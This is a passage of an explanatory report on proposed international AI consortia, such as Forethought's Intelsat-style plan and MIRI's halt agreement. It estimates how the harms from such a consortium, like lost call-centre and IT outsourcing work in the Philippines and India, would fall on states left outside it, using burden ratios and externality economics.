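# AI harms that would fall mainly on states outside an international AI consortium

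## Who would be inside an AI consortium and who would be left out

In a joint project for frontier AI, several governments pool money, chips and researchers to build the most capable AI models together. Today private companies, mostly in the United States and China, compete to build those models. Since 2023, AI governance researchers have published several designs that would replace this competition with a single shared project, and the best-known of them would also stop or hinder comparable work elsewhere. A consortium is a group of states that jointly develops the most advanced AI and limits its development by others. States with a share in its decisions are members, and all other states are non-members.

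No consortium exists as of December 2026. The nearest new venture is the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), which the French presidency announced on 2 December in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). Seven countries are behind it, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026), and private partners have promised €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. The lab aims to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, but it cannot control what anyone else trains. Its budget is also small beside the hundreds of billions of dollars that Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected a leading computing cluster to require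 by 2030.

A looser grouping formed in October 2026, when the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision, a declaration on using "super intelligence" to speed up science. According to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026), the declaration also covers researchers' access to computing and new ways of funding research. Building a model together is a different and much larger undertaking.

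### Why people propose a joint project

The usual argument for a consortium is that a company or country that slows down to test its models risks falling behind a rival that does not. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes how developers who now compete could, inside one project, settle on a better balance between building AI and making it safe.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, develops the case further. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. A project with even a short monopoly on building AGI could pause for a few months at a dangerous moment and more easily guard the trained model against theft. Several governments would also watch one another, which lowers the chance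 that a single country ends up in sole control. Belfield adds that countries could share the cost. Particle physicists in Europe pooled their money at CERN when accelerators outgrew national budgets, and computing clusters may be outgrowing them too.

Some of the serious doubts about such a project come from its proposers. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* lists bureaucracy, weaker innovation and the concentration of power among the drawbacks, and a footnote in the newsletter edition says its author has grown more hesitant since first writing it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that a global project would require perhaps unprecedented coordination and could become powerful relative to any single member state. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025)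 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that nobody yet knows how to give very advanced AI the goals its makers intend. This objection is more basic because pooling the work would not provide a way to do that.

### Who gets in, and what outsiders may not do

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of the new organisation that China has promoted, describes two ways in which international AI bodies recruit members. Some bring together like-minded states and accept a small membership in exchange for cohesion. Others, including WAICO, admit as many states as they can and accept weaker shared principles. Designs for a joint project differ in the same way.

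*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an early design for a consortium that any state could join. One highly secure facility would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Signatory states would order cloud-computing companies to block any training run on their territory above a set limit. The suggested limit was 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to train a model; by Belfield's figures, GPT-4 had already taken about twenty times that many. Signatories would also refuse to export AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out. The benefits would go to signatories, though few of a signatory's scientists might see the most sensitive research. The proposal is now mainly of historical interest. Miotti has since taken a harder position, calling on governments to ban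 superintelligence outright in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan is a club and the most fully specified of the designs. It has nine founding states. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are included because making advanced chips depends on their companies. Taiwan makes most of the best chips but is not a founder, because its presence would make it harder to bring in China later.

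Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which the draft treaty defines by a threshold of 10<sup>27</sup> operations. A non-member that observes the same limit and does not attack members would be "in good standing" and would receive some access to models and a share of the profits. A non-member that refuses would lose all AI-related trade. The draft lists the right to buy frontier chips as a benefit of membership, so even a non-member in good standing is not guaranteed access to them.

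Votes would be allocated by equity. The United States would hold 52% of it and the other eight founders 15% together. Later entrants could buy up to 23%, and countries in good standing would hold the remaining 10%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model and whether a particular non-member is in good standing, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The founders' combined 67% is just over two thirds, so if they agreed among themselves, they could carry any decision against the wishes of every country that joined later.

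These rules are modelled on Intelsat, a satellite organisation. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States and a group of mostly rich allies set it up in 1964 to run a global communications system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed its votes plus another 12.5%, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. American negotiators preferred a small group for speed and expected developing countries to accept the terms later. Agreements that took effect in 1973 loosened the terms by capping the American share at 40% and making regional systems easier to set up. Forethought's treaty also provides for renegotiation no later than five years after the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner, but outsiders might have little left to bargain with by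 then.

Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and leading Western companies. The allies would come from Europe, East Asia (including Taiwan) and the Commonwealth. They would have less formal power than in Forethought's plan, because Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions and only notify or consult them. They could gain leverage by threatening to leave and take their money, energy or chip factories with them. The plan would not legally ban training elsewhere. It would rely on control of the chip supply, since one to three companies dominate many of the steps in making chips. Those companies could sell their best products to the partnership first or exclusively, and older chips would then pass to licensed bodies in participating states. Belfield would exclude China because of the risk of espionage, and mentions benefits for poorer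 countries only in a footnote, calling for more research.

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would instead lead a coalition that halts the advance of AI, possibly for decades. Training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be illegal for everyone, including members, and inspectors would monitor any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. All states could sign, but the governing council would start with two seats, and each of the two powers could veto the technical body's decisions. Countries that did not sign would lose access to AI chips and the means of making them, and could face sanctions or stronger measures if they continued to advance AI. The coalition would not be a consortium during the halt, because it would not develop AI, but it could become one later, since Scher and colleagues suggest a jointly monitored development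 project as one of the conditions for lifting the limits. AI Futures' *AI 2040* would also delay superintelligence, but it would widen access by making AI research public and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up.

### How many people live inside

Forethought gives no population figures, but the nine founding countries in its plan have about 770 million people in 2026, or 9% of the world's 8.3 billion. The United States has about 349 million, Japan 122 million, Germany 84 million, the United Kingdom 70 million, South Korea 52 million, Canada 40 million, Australia 27 million, the Netherlands 18 million and New Zealand 5 million. The United States, with 4% of the world's people, would have more than half of the votes. Forethought concedes that the plan under-represents most of humanity, but defends it as perhaps the best that the US government would accept.

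Belfield's partnership would reach about 14% if every EU country took part. Adding China or India to the nine founders would raise the figure more.

| Members | People inside | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Nine founding states | 0.77 billion | 9% |
| Nine, plus the other 25 EU states | 1.12 billion | 13% |
| Nine, plus China | 2.18 billion | 26% |
| Nine, plus India | 2.24 billion | 27% |
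| Nine, plus China, India and the other EU states | 4.0 billion | 48% |
| United States and China only | 1.76 billion | 21% |

Even the broadest of these groups would leave out more than half of the world's people, including everyone in Africa and Latin America. The number of people left out is a poor guide to harm, however, because nine tenths of any harm that affected everyone equally would already fall outside the nine founders. It matters more which countries are left out, what their economies depend on and how they can respond.

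India has a large industry that sells outsourced services, such as software work and customer support, to companies in rich countries. If AI took over much of that work, the customers would be inside the consortium, but many of the people who lost their income would be outside it unless India were a member. None of the four designs makes India a founder or gives it an initial seat on the governing council. IANS noted that India is also not among the countries that endorsed the Kyoto Vision.

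China also matters because it is one of the two main centres of frontier development, so it can retaliate if it is harmed. According to Belfield, a rival that expects to lose the race can give in, reach an agreement, or threaten escalating coercion, from sanctions and cyberattacks to blockades and military strikes. A consortium that excluded China would have to consider those responses whenever it acted at China's expense, but it would have much less to fear from Kenya or Bangladesh. Forethought encourages China to join as a later member, partly because its absence could lead to racing or conflict. Under the voting rules above, though, China would join with at most 23% of the equity, too little to block the founders.

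The remaining EU states would add only four percentage points to the population share, but they are rich and could close their large market to the consortium's products. The consortium's two EU founders would also be in an awkward position, because the EU largely sets trade policy for all its members. Germany, for example, could hardly cut off AI-related trade with France. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together such countries can preserve some choice. That option is much more open to Europe than to most poor countries.

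Belfield argues that companies have little reason to count the damage they do to others, because they do not bear it themselves. A national or allied project would have to take that damage into account, and may be safer as a result. This argument holds for damage within the participating countries but gives little reason to expect less damage elsewhere, and Hausenloy and colleagues expected developing states to suffer some of the worst effects of dangerous AI. The remaining question is which harms a consortium could impose on other countries while suffering little from them itself. No consortium exists to observe, so the evidence has to come from today's unequal control of AI, and any conclusion about a future consortium is an extrapolation.

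## How to measure whether a harm is exported

A consortium could do great damage to other countries without any ill will, by leaving their losses out of its decisions. Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people outside the decision. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) gives pollution as the textbook case. A factory owner weighs fuel and wages against sales, but ignores the neighbours' medical bills and the local hotel's lost guests that result from the pollution. The cost to society is then larger than the cost to the owner, and the factory produces too much. A decision-maker who bears a cost has internalised it, and so has a reason to count it.

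Helbling describes two remedies. Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of harm they cause. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that victims and polluters could bargain instead, as long as property rights are clear, bargaining costs are low and both sides know the same facts. Neither remedy works well between states. Nobody could tax a group that included the United States. To bargain, the more than 180 governments outside Forethought's nine founders would have to agree on a common offer, while knowing less than the members about what the models could do. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, describe the same problem for new technology in general. A government can tax the winners in its own country to compensate the losers there, but no global institution makes such transfers across borders,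 and most governments put their own citizens first.

Governments sometimes count foreign losses when they measure harm, but other countries can't rely on it, as US climate policy shows. The social cost of carbon is the damage done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. During Donald Trump's first term, the US Environmental Protection Agency began to count only the damage inside the United States. *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (Agarwala and Tol, 2026) reports that the official estimate fell from $43 to between $3 and $5 a tonne, partly because of higher discount rates, which shrink the value of future damage. The Biden administration returned to a global figure in 2021, and the agency raised it to $190 in 2023. In 2025, the second Trump administration told agencies to ignore the number unless a statute requires it.

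Agarwala and Tol also propose a measure of harm between countries, which they call net liability:

net liability = (own emissions × damage per tonne abroad) − (others' emissions × damage per tonne at home)

If we take the climate harm a country inflicts on others and subtract the harm it suffers from them, the result is negative for most countries. The countries with positive results tend to be middle-income, with carbon-intensive economies. If non-members had stopped frontier training, an AI consortium would suffer close to no harm from them, and nearly all the harm between the two groups would fall on non-members. But a total in dollars depends heavily on how many people live inside and outside the consortium, so it can't show whether members bear a disproportionately small share of the harm.

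### Outside share and burden ratio

Let D<sub>in</sub> be the total cost of a harm to members and D<sub>out</sub> the total cost to non-members. Where the harm is uncertain, both are expected costs, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $10,000 counts as $1,000. The outside share is the fraction of the total that falls on non-members:

outside share = D<sub>out</sub> / (D<sub>in</sub> + D<sub>out</sub>)

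This looks like the obvious measure, but with only about 9% of the world's people inside, it comes to about 91% even for a harm that costs everyone the same. A harm ten times as costly for each member as for each outsider would still have an outside share of 49%. The burden ratio removes the effect of population by comparing costs per person, where N<sub>in</sub> and N<sub>out</sub> are the numbers of people inside and outside:

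burden ratio = (D<sub>out</sub> / N<sub>out</sub>) / (D<sub>in</sub> / N<sub>in</sub>)

A ratio of 1 means the harm affects both groups equally. A harm is exported if it results from the consortium's decisions and its ratio is well above 1.

To see why the difference matters, suppose that 0.76 billion people live inside the consortium and 7.4 billion outside, roughly as in Forethought's plan. Members are considering a risky decision, such as releasing a powerful model early, that would bring them $0.5 trillion but also cause one of two harms.

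| | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person outside | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost per person inside | $1,000 | $50 |
| Total cost outside | $7.4 trillion | $7.4 trillion |
| Total cost inside | $0.76 trillion | $0.038 trillion |
| Outside share | 91% | 99.5% |
| Burden ratio | 1 | 20 |
| Members' gain minus their own cost | −$0.26 trillion | +$0.46 trillion |

If members count only their own costs, they avoid causing harm A but still cause harm B, which is only slightly smaller for the world as a whole. The outside share is nearly the same in both columns, but the burden ratio is twenty times higher for harm B.

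Even at a ratio of 1, members' self-interest protects non-members only when the harm to members exceeds what they stand to gain. The decision is worth about $658 to each member, so a harm costing each member $1,000 is enough to stop it. If the total gain were $1 trillion instead, members would accept harm A too, and the world would lose more than $8 trillion.

The example also assumes that members care nothing for anyone else, which is probably too harsh. If they valued each dollar lost outside the consortium at a little over six cents, harm B would deter them as well. Bargaining could in theory also prevent harm B, since non-members could each pay about $62 to cover the members' forgone profit and avoid losing $1,000. In practice, non-members would struggle to collect the money, and a consortium paid to hold back would have a reason to threaten more harm.

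Both sides of the ratio are averages, which can hide how unevenly losses are spread. Suppose a harm costs $10,000 per person in one country of 100 million people and nothing in any other non-member. Averaged over all 7.4 billion people in non-member countries, the loss is $135 each. If members also lose $135 each, the burden ratio is 1 for non-members as a whole but 74 for that one country. The ratio is therefore worth calculating for single countries as well as for all non-members together. Inside the consortium, the losses of whoever holds the votes matter more than the average. Under Forethought's rules, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone, so it might also disregard a harm to Japan or Germany.

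### What a dollar's loss means to poor people

So far a loss of $1,000 has counted the same wherever it falls. Economists often doubt that it should, as Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026) explain in *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy*. Under a common assumption about how well-being rises with spending, losing $10 hurts a person who lives on $100 as much as losing $1,000 hurts a person who lives on $10,000. The problem is worse for deaths, because many studies value a life by what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying, and richer people can pay more. By one calculation that Zito Guerriero and colleagues cite, this method counts one death in Ireland as much as 76 in Niger.

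Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) examined a correction that the US government allowed its agencies to use from 2023 and withdrew in January 2025. It multiplies each loss by a weight that depends on the income of the people who bear it:

weight = (their income / US median income)<sup>−1.4</sup>

With an exponent of 1.4, people with half the US income get a weight of about 2.6, and people with a third of it get nearly 5. When Prest and colleagues applied these weights country by country, the social cost of carbon rose almost eightfold. The choice of exponent is partly an ethical judgement, and raising it to 2 makes the increase more than 25-fold.

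Weights can reverse the conclusion about who bears most of a harm. Agarwala and Tol assume that poorer countries are more vulnerable to climate change. By their central figure, a country with a third of another's income loses about one and a half times as large a share of its income, but only half as many dollars per person. If an AI harm followed the same pattern, the unweighted burden ratio between a rich member and this poorer non-member would be about 0.5, as if the harm fell mainly on the member. With the weights, the ratio would be about 2.3.

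Weighting would not change the decision of a consortium that looked only at its own costs. The ratio in plain dollars is therefore better for predicting what members would do, while the weighted ratio better reflects how much the harm matters. Published estimates seldom give both. Zito Guerriero and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of studies estimating the social cost of carbon between 2020 and 2025 used such weights, down from almost 40% in the early 2000s.

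### Losses that come through prices

Smoke damages a town directly, but people can also lose money because a price changes. If the price of copper falls by $100 a tonne, a mine earns $100 less on each tonne it sells and the buyer saves $100. Economists call this kind of loss a pecuniary externality and often leave it out when adding up costs and benefits, because the buyer's gain cancels the seller's loss.

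That practice is much harder to defend when the buyer and the seller live in different countries. Korinek and Stiglitz use a simple model in which one country exports natural resources, N, and advanced economies combine them with skilled labour, L, to produce world output, Y:

Y = L<sup>γ</sup> N<sup>1−γ</sup>

In competitive markets, skilled labour receives the share γ of output and the resource exporter receives the rest. In a hypothetical example, world output is $100 billion and the exporter's share is 20%, so it earns $20 billion. AI then raises output to $120 billion but halves the exporter's share to 10%, because production needs fewer resources. The exporter's income falls by $8 billion to $12 billion, while the advanced economies' income rises from $80 billion to $108 billion. The exporter's terms of trade have worsened, meaning that what it sells now buys less of what it imports.

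The advanced economies could pay the exporter $8 billion and still be much better off. Under the Kaldor–Hicks test, which underlies much cost-benefit analysis, the change counts as an improvement because they could pay, even if they don't. Zito Guerriero and colleagues recount the economist Amartya Sen's objection that the test is unnecessary if the winners do pay, since everyone is then better off, and that if they don't, a change can pass the test while making some people worse off for the benefit of others. When the winners are inside a consortium and the losers are outside, non-payment is more likely unless members have committed to payments in advance.

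Price losses also weaken the members' own reasons for restraint. When a non-member's exports become cheaper, members who buy them gain from the same price drop that harms the non-member. By contrast, nobody profits from factory smoke itself, and the factory owner would gladly produce without it.

Subtracting members' gains from D<sub>in</sub> could make it negative, which would make the burden ratio meaningless. It is better to count only members' losses in D<sub>in</sub> and to put their gains on the other side of the decision, with the $0.5 trillion in the example above. Non-members' losses should be counted net of their gains, since non-members aren't making the decision. For example, a country that earns less from its exports may also pay less for imports that AI has made cheaper, and those savings should be subtracted from its loss.

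### Worse off than under what?

Every estimate of harm compares the world with some alternative, called a baseline. Forethought makes this point about an international project, which it compares with a US government project, regulated private companies and a UN-led project. It expects a US-led coalition to be more likely than the United States alone to formally agree to share benefits, but less legitimate than a UN-led project.

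Three baselines matter most for non-members: a world without advanced AI, an uncoordinated race between companies and countries, and a wider consortium that admits many more states. The same outcome can look like a harm or a benefit depending on the baseline. For example, if a country outside a narrow consortium ends up with an income of $92 billion, that looks like a harm only if its income would have been higher under the chosen baseline.

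| Baseline (invented figures) | Income under the baseline | Effect of the narrow consortium |
|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | $100 billion | Loss of $8 billion |
| Uncoordinated race | $90 billion | Gain of $2 billion |
| Wider consortium, with this country inside | $97 billion | Loss of $5 billion |

A world without advanced AI is the easiest baseline to use, because data from before the technology spread already exist. It is also the least realistic, since AI is already here and a country can't escape its effects by declining to build it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that misuse and accidents cross borders, so even good national rules may not protect the country that adopts them.

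A race is the fairer comparison for deciding whether a consortium would make outsiders worse off than they would otherwise be. A race would itself be hard on outsiders. Hausenloy and colleagues note that single developing countries already struggle to restrain global technology companies, and they wanted a consortium with open membership partly so that such countries could influence AI. A narrow consortium could improve on a race and still look bad compared with an open one.

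The $8 billion the country loses relative to a world without AI includes two kinds of harm. $3 billion of it would remain even if the country joined the wider consortium, because AI causes that loss whoever builds it. The other $5 billion comes from being left out, perhaps because the country has no share of the profits or can't buy the best chips. An analyst can separate the two by asking which losses would disappear if the country were admitted and the technology stayed the same.

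This distinction limits what today's evidence can show. Figures on lost jobs or AI-assisted fraud mostly reflect AI's effects under competition, and a consortium might increase or reduce those harms. Evidence on exclusion is scarcer, and the closest examples are export controls, such as US, Japanese and Dutch restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment for China.

### Three routes to a high burden ratio

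A burden ratio can rise above 1 because the jobs, crops or exports that a technology displaces are concentrated in countries that have no say over it. Geography and trade can produce this pattern without members intending it or even knowing about it, much as warming does more damage in countries that are already hot.

Weaker defences can have the same effect when a threat reaches everyone. A new kind of cyberattack might strike banks in every country in the same week, and do far more damage where banks have few security staff and no state agency to help them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes wide differences in governments' ability to audit, monitor and govern AI, which leave countries that adopt systems built elsewhere especially exposed. It adds that well-governed states remain exposed indirectly, through shared infrastructure, data flows and supply chains. Some of the damage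 would therefore come back to members, and that part belongs in D<sub>in</sub>. If a threat is severe enough to overwhelm everyone's defences, as some catastrophes would be, the ratio falls back towards 1.

The remaining way to export harm is for members to choose the target. They could refuse to sell chips to a particular country, or threaten it, while exempting themselves. Carbon emissions have no equivalent, because carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere and an emitter can't aim it. Forethought's draft reserves some benefits for non-members in good standing, including a promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty, so a country that fell out with the consortium would lose that protection along with its trade in AI products. Members who choose a target would still lose sales or face retaliation, but they could pick countries where they expect little of either. They would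 also have less reason to prevent this damage than to prevent a side effect, because hurting the target may be how they get what they want.

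## Lost work in economies that sell services abroad

Many companies in rich countries buy office work abroad. A bank in Ohio, for example, can hire a firm in Manila to answer its customers' calls. This trade, known as business process outsourcing (BPO), boomed from the late 1990s because foreign labour was cheaper, and the pay gap is still wide. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers* (Rogelberg, August 2026) put call-centre pay at about $243 to $1,948 a month in the Philippines, against an average of $2,866 in the United States.

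The Philippine industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, as the economist JC Punongbayan wrote in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That is about $340 for every Filipino, and Daily Tribune's *IBPAP to tweak IT-BPM's growth forecast* (2026) puts the revenue at over 8.5% of national output. Contact centres, which handle calls and chats, account for 1.68 million of the jobs. India's industry does more software work than the Philippine one. It employs well over five million people and earns roughly $220 billion a year from abroad, or about $150 per Indian. Neither country is among the nine founders in Forethought's plan.

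### How the saving and the loss end up in different countries

Suppose an American bank pays a Manila supplier $2.1 million a year for 100 agents, or $21,000 per agent, which is about the industry's average revenue per worker. An American AI company offers to handle the same calls for $600,000. The bank switches and saves $1.5 million, and the AI company gains a customer. The supplier loses $2.1 million, much of which it used to spend on wages in Manila. Nobody in the United States loses anything, so for this contract the cost to members is zero and the burden ratio has no upper limit.

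If the 100 agents had worked in Ohio, the bank would have borne part of the cost of their lost jobs. American states fund unemployment insurance through a tax on employers, and a company's rate usually rises when its former staff claim benefits. Workers who lose their jobs in Ohio can also vote against the politicians who let it happen. Agents in Manila can't claim benefits from Ohio's insurance fund or vote there.

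These workers have little protection in their own countries. When a client leaves, a Philippine employer can put its agents on "floating status" (Ammachchi, 2026, *The Philippine Paradox*). They formally keep their jobs for up to six months, but have no work and normally no pay. At least 1,500 people at TTEC, a Texas company with call centres in the Philippines, were allegedly put on floating status. Former employees told the labour department that the American telecoms company Verizon had ended its contract. They did not blame AI, but workers would be in the same position if a client switched to AI.

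AI can also reduce the work under a contract without ending it. Ponce, a Philippine agent quoted by Hiru News, works for a company that offers its clients an AI assistant. When the assistant solves a problem, the call never reaches a person, "leaving us with no tasks to work on", Ponce said.

### What the employment figures show

Global call-centre employment peaked in December 2023 and has since fallen by 5.3%, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026. Revelio compiles workforce data, largely from online professional profiles. Of its 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight show a fall from a year earlier. The decline started in high-income countries.

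Companies often move call centres between countries, but this leaves the world total about the same, so a falling total means that fewer people do this work worldwide. Revelio also compares call centres in middle-income countries with other office and administrative jobs there. Employment in the two followed similar trends until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Since then, call-centre employment has stalled or declined while other white-collar employment has grown, so a general slump is an unlikely explanation. The comparison doesn't prove that AI was the cause, because something else could have affected call centres in particular, and online profiles probably miss many agents in poorer countries.

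In Revelio's data, only 10.8% of former call-centre workers who move to other jobs go into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. For many of them, the lasting loss is a pay cut much smaller than their full wage.

Employment in the Philippine outsourcing industry was still growing in 2025. IBPAP, the industry association, counted 1.9 million workers that year, up from 1.82 million in 2024 (Manila Bulletin, 2026). Contact centres accounted for about 60,000 of the increase. In *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026), the contact-centre association presents AI as a benefit to its members. *滙豐報告：AI 未致菲律賓 BPO 就業崩潰 營收目標反遭下修* (方, 2026) reports that HSBC analysts found no AI-driven collapse in jobs either. They suggested that AI may have strengthened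 the industry by making workers more productive and quality checks simpler.

Both sets of figures can be right. A company has a reason to replace an agent once AI costs less than the agent, and as AI gets cheaper, that would happen sooner for an American earning $2,866 a month than for a Filipino earning $1,000. Low wages would therefore protect Philippine jobs for a while, and some of the work that still needs people might move to Manila. But the protection would wear off as AI became cheaper and more reliable.

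The Philippines' IT-BPM industry expects slower growth. In July 2026, IBPAP (2026) published a new range for 2028, well below the target it had set in 2022. *AI, global competition force Philippines' IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (Cruz, 2026) gives the old target and the forecasts for the years between.

| | Workers | Revenue | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.90 million | $40.0 billion | $21,100 |
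| 2026, forecast | 1.96 million | $42.3 billion | $21,600 |
| 2027, forecast | 1.99 million | $45.3 billion | $22,800 |
| 2028, low case | 1.85 million | $43.3 billion | $23,400 |
| 2028, high case | 2.14 million | $50.5 billion | $23,600 |
| 2028, target from 2022 | 2.50 million | $59.0 billion | $23,600 |

In the low case, the industry would earn 8% more than in 2025 with 50,000 fewer people. Yet revenue per worker in 2028 is almost the same in the new range as in the old target. IBPAP now expects to win less work, but its estimate of the workers needed for a given amount of work has hardly changed. AI could be the reason, since a problem that an AI assistant solves in the United States is never sent to a worker in the Philippines. But IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, also pointed to geopolitics, hesitant buyers and rival centres in South Africa, Egypt, Poland, Vietnam, Colombia and Costa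 Rica. Work that moves from Manila to Cairo is a loss to the Philippines but not to non-members as a whole.

The old target was also ambitious. Punongbayan calculates in The Straits Times that the workforce would have had to grow about 9.6% a year to reach 2.5 million by 2028. The high case needs about 4%, close to the recent rate. He concludes that the cut to the target looks partly like a correction and doesn't by itself prove an AI shock.

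Ammachchi's figures give weak support for his view that revenue growing faster than employment is a sign of automation. Revenue grew 9.2% and employment 8.2% in 2023, and the figures for 2025 were 5% and 4.4%. The gap widens to 1.7 percentage points only in the forecast for 2026. Ordinary price rises could account for gaps of that size. The Philippine central bank is less optimistic than the industry about revenue. 方 reports that the bank has cut its growth forecast from 4% to 2.5% for 2026 and from 4% to 3% for 2027.

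### Why growth so far may not last

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, is the best-known optimist. He argues that if AI were displacing office workers on a large scale, it would show up first in the Philippines and India. Rogelberg reports that Slok found Philippine outsourcing jobs rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled. Slok also notes that between 2021 and July 2026 unemployment fell from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines and from around 7% to 6% in India.

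National unemployment is a poor test of this. India and the Philippines were both still recovering from the pandemic in 2021. The Philippines also has a labour force of roughly 50 million, so if one in ten outsourcing workers became unemployed, the national rate would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points. The effect in India would be even smaller.

Slok explains the growth in jobs by the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal, because people found more uses for cheaper energy. Slok similarly expects companies to serve more customers through more channels if each customer service call costs less.

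How much demand would have to grow depends on how much human time AI saves. If AI removes a share *a* of the human time each case takes, the number of workers stays the same only if the number of cases is multiplied by

1 / (1 − a)

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a large call centre where an AI assistant helped workers resolve 15% more issues per hour. This cuts the time per issue by 13%, so the centre would need 15% more cases to keep everyone employed. Cheaper service could plausibly bring in that much extra demand. But AI agents that act on their own may save much more time. Revelio Labs reports that the head of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said they could cut customer-support costs by 25% to 50%. If all of the saving came from human time, keeping everyone employed would take a third more cases at 25% and twice as many at 50%. If an AI agent did 90% of the work, it would take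 ten times as many. Growth while AI only assists workers is therefore weak evidence that growth will continue once AI agents act on their own.

The combined headcount of four of India's largest IT suppliers, Tata Consultancy Services, Infosys, Wipro and HCL, fell by more than 42,000 in two years, according to EnterpriseAM's *The decoupling of revenue and headcount*. Tata Consultancy Services alone announced 12,000 job cuts in 2025, the most in its history. The four companies employ about 1.4 million people, so the fall is around 3%. That figure excludes smaller suppliers and foreign companies' own offices in India, some of which may have hired the workers who left. In *Make India the HQ of global infotech calls* (Nambiar, 2026), an industry veteran argues that AI will multiply the demand for software. But according to the article's own summary, the link between revenue and headcount is weakening,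 which would limit how many jobs the extra demand created.

Jamaica has suffered a much steeper decline. Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026) reported in July that outsourcing employment there had fallen by a third in two years, to about 40,000. Jamaica has under three million people, so a proportional loss in the Philippines would be some 800,000 jobs. The industry's president, Yoni Epstein, blamed low productivity, Hurricane Melissa and a shortage of workers. Epstein has an interest in reassuring clients, but the hurricane is a credible alternative explanation, and nobody has separated its effect from AI's.

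Punongbayan cites a June 2026 review by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, that found large-scale displacement still limited, even where AI had changed how people work. An ILO working paper that Revelio Labs summarises finds that the jobs most open to automation are a small share of employment in lower-income countries. However, many are entry-level office jobs that have given women and young people a route into secure work. A country could lose that route if employers hired fewer people for these jobs, even without mass dismissals that would appear in the statistics.

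### American measures against offshoring

American policy also threatens these jobs, independently of AI. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Senate, would make companies that move call-centre jobs abroad ineligible for federal grants and loans. In October 2026, a union official described it and two similar Michigan bills in *CWA on Call Centers and Ohio AFL-CIO on Election Prep*, an episode of America's Work Force Union Podcast. Texas, Louisiana and New York have already passed comparable laws. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, has also made proposals for bringing such work back to the US. The Philippine government is lobbying against the American proposals, and Manila Bulletin's *Protect IT-BPM's global edge* (2026) supports that effort.

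The United States has also acted against Indian companies. On 8 October it suspended Infosys, Tata, Wipro, HCL and two other outsourcing firms from a programme that employers use when sponsoring foreign workers for permanent residence (IANS, *Vance targets foreign IT outsourcing firms*, 2026). The direct effect is small because, by Nambiar's count, Indian IT companies received fewer than 1,400 of the 117,849 certifications issued in the previous year. GTRI, a trade research group, fears that the United States could target outsourcing itself next (Deccan Chronicle, *US Move Against IT Firms Signals Protectionist Shift, Risks India's Exports*, 2026).

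These measures can't easily explain Revelio's figures. If companies were bringing calls home, call-centre jobs in rich countries would be growing, but the decline began in those countries. The measures may still affect the Philippine forecasts, because clients who expect restrictions can postpone expansion before any law takes effect. Punongbayan recommends studying that effect separately from automation.

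AI could nevertheless make such laws easier to pass. A Philippine agent paid $1,100 a month, near the middle of the range there, earns about $21,000 a year less than an American one. Bringing 100 jobs home would therefore add about $2.1 million a year to a company's wage bill. If AI did four fifths of the work, the company would need only 20 people, and hiring them at home would add about $420,000 a year. Members could then protect some of their own agents' jobs while the Philippines lost all 100. This is an extrapolation, but American unions and legislators already want the jobs back.

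### Rich countries have more work that AI can do

There is a serious objection to treating lost office work as an exported harm: rich countries have much more of it to lose. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, measured how exposed 141 countries are to frontier AI. An occupation's exposure reflects how much of its working time current AI could save. A country's exposure is the average over its workers:

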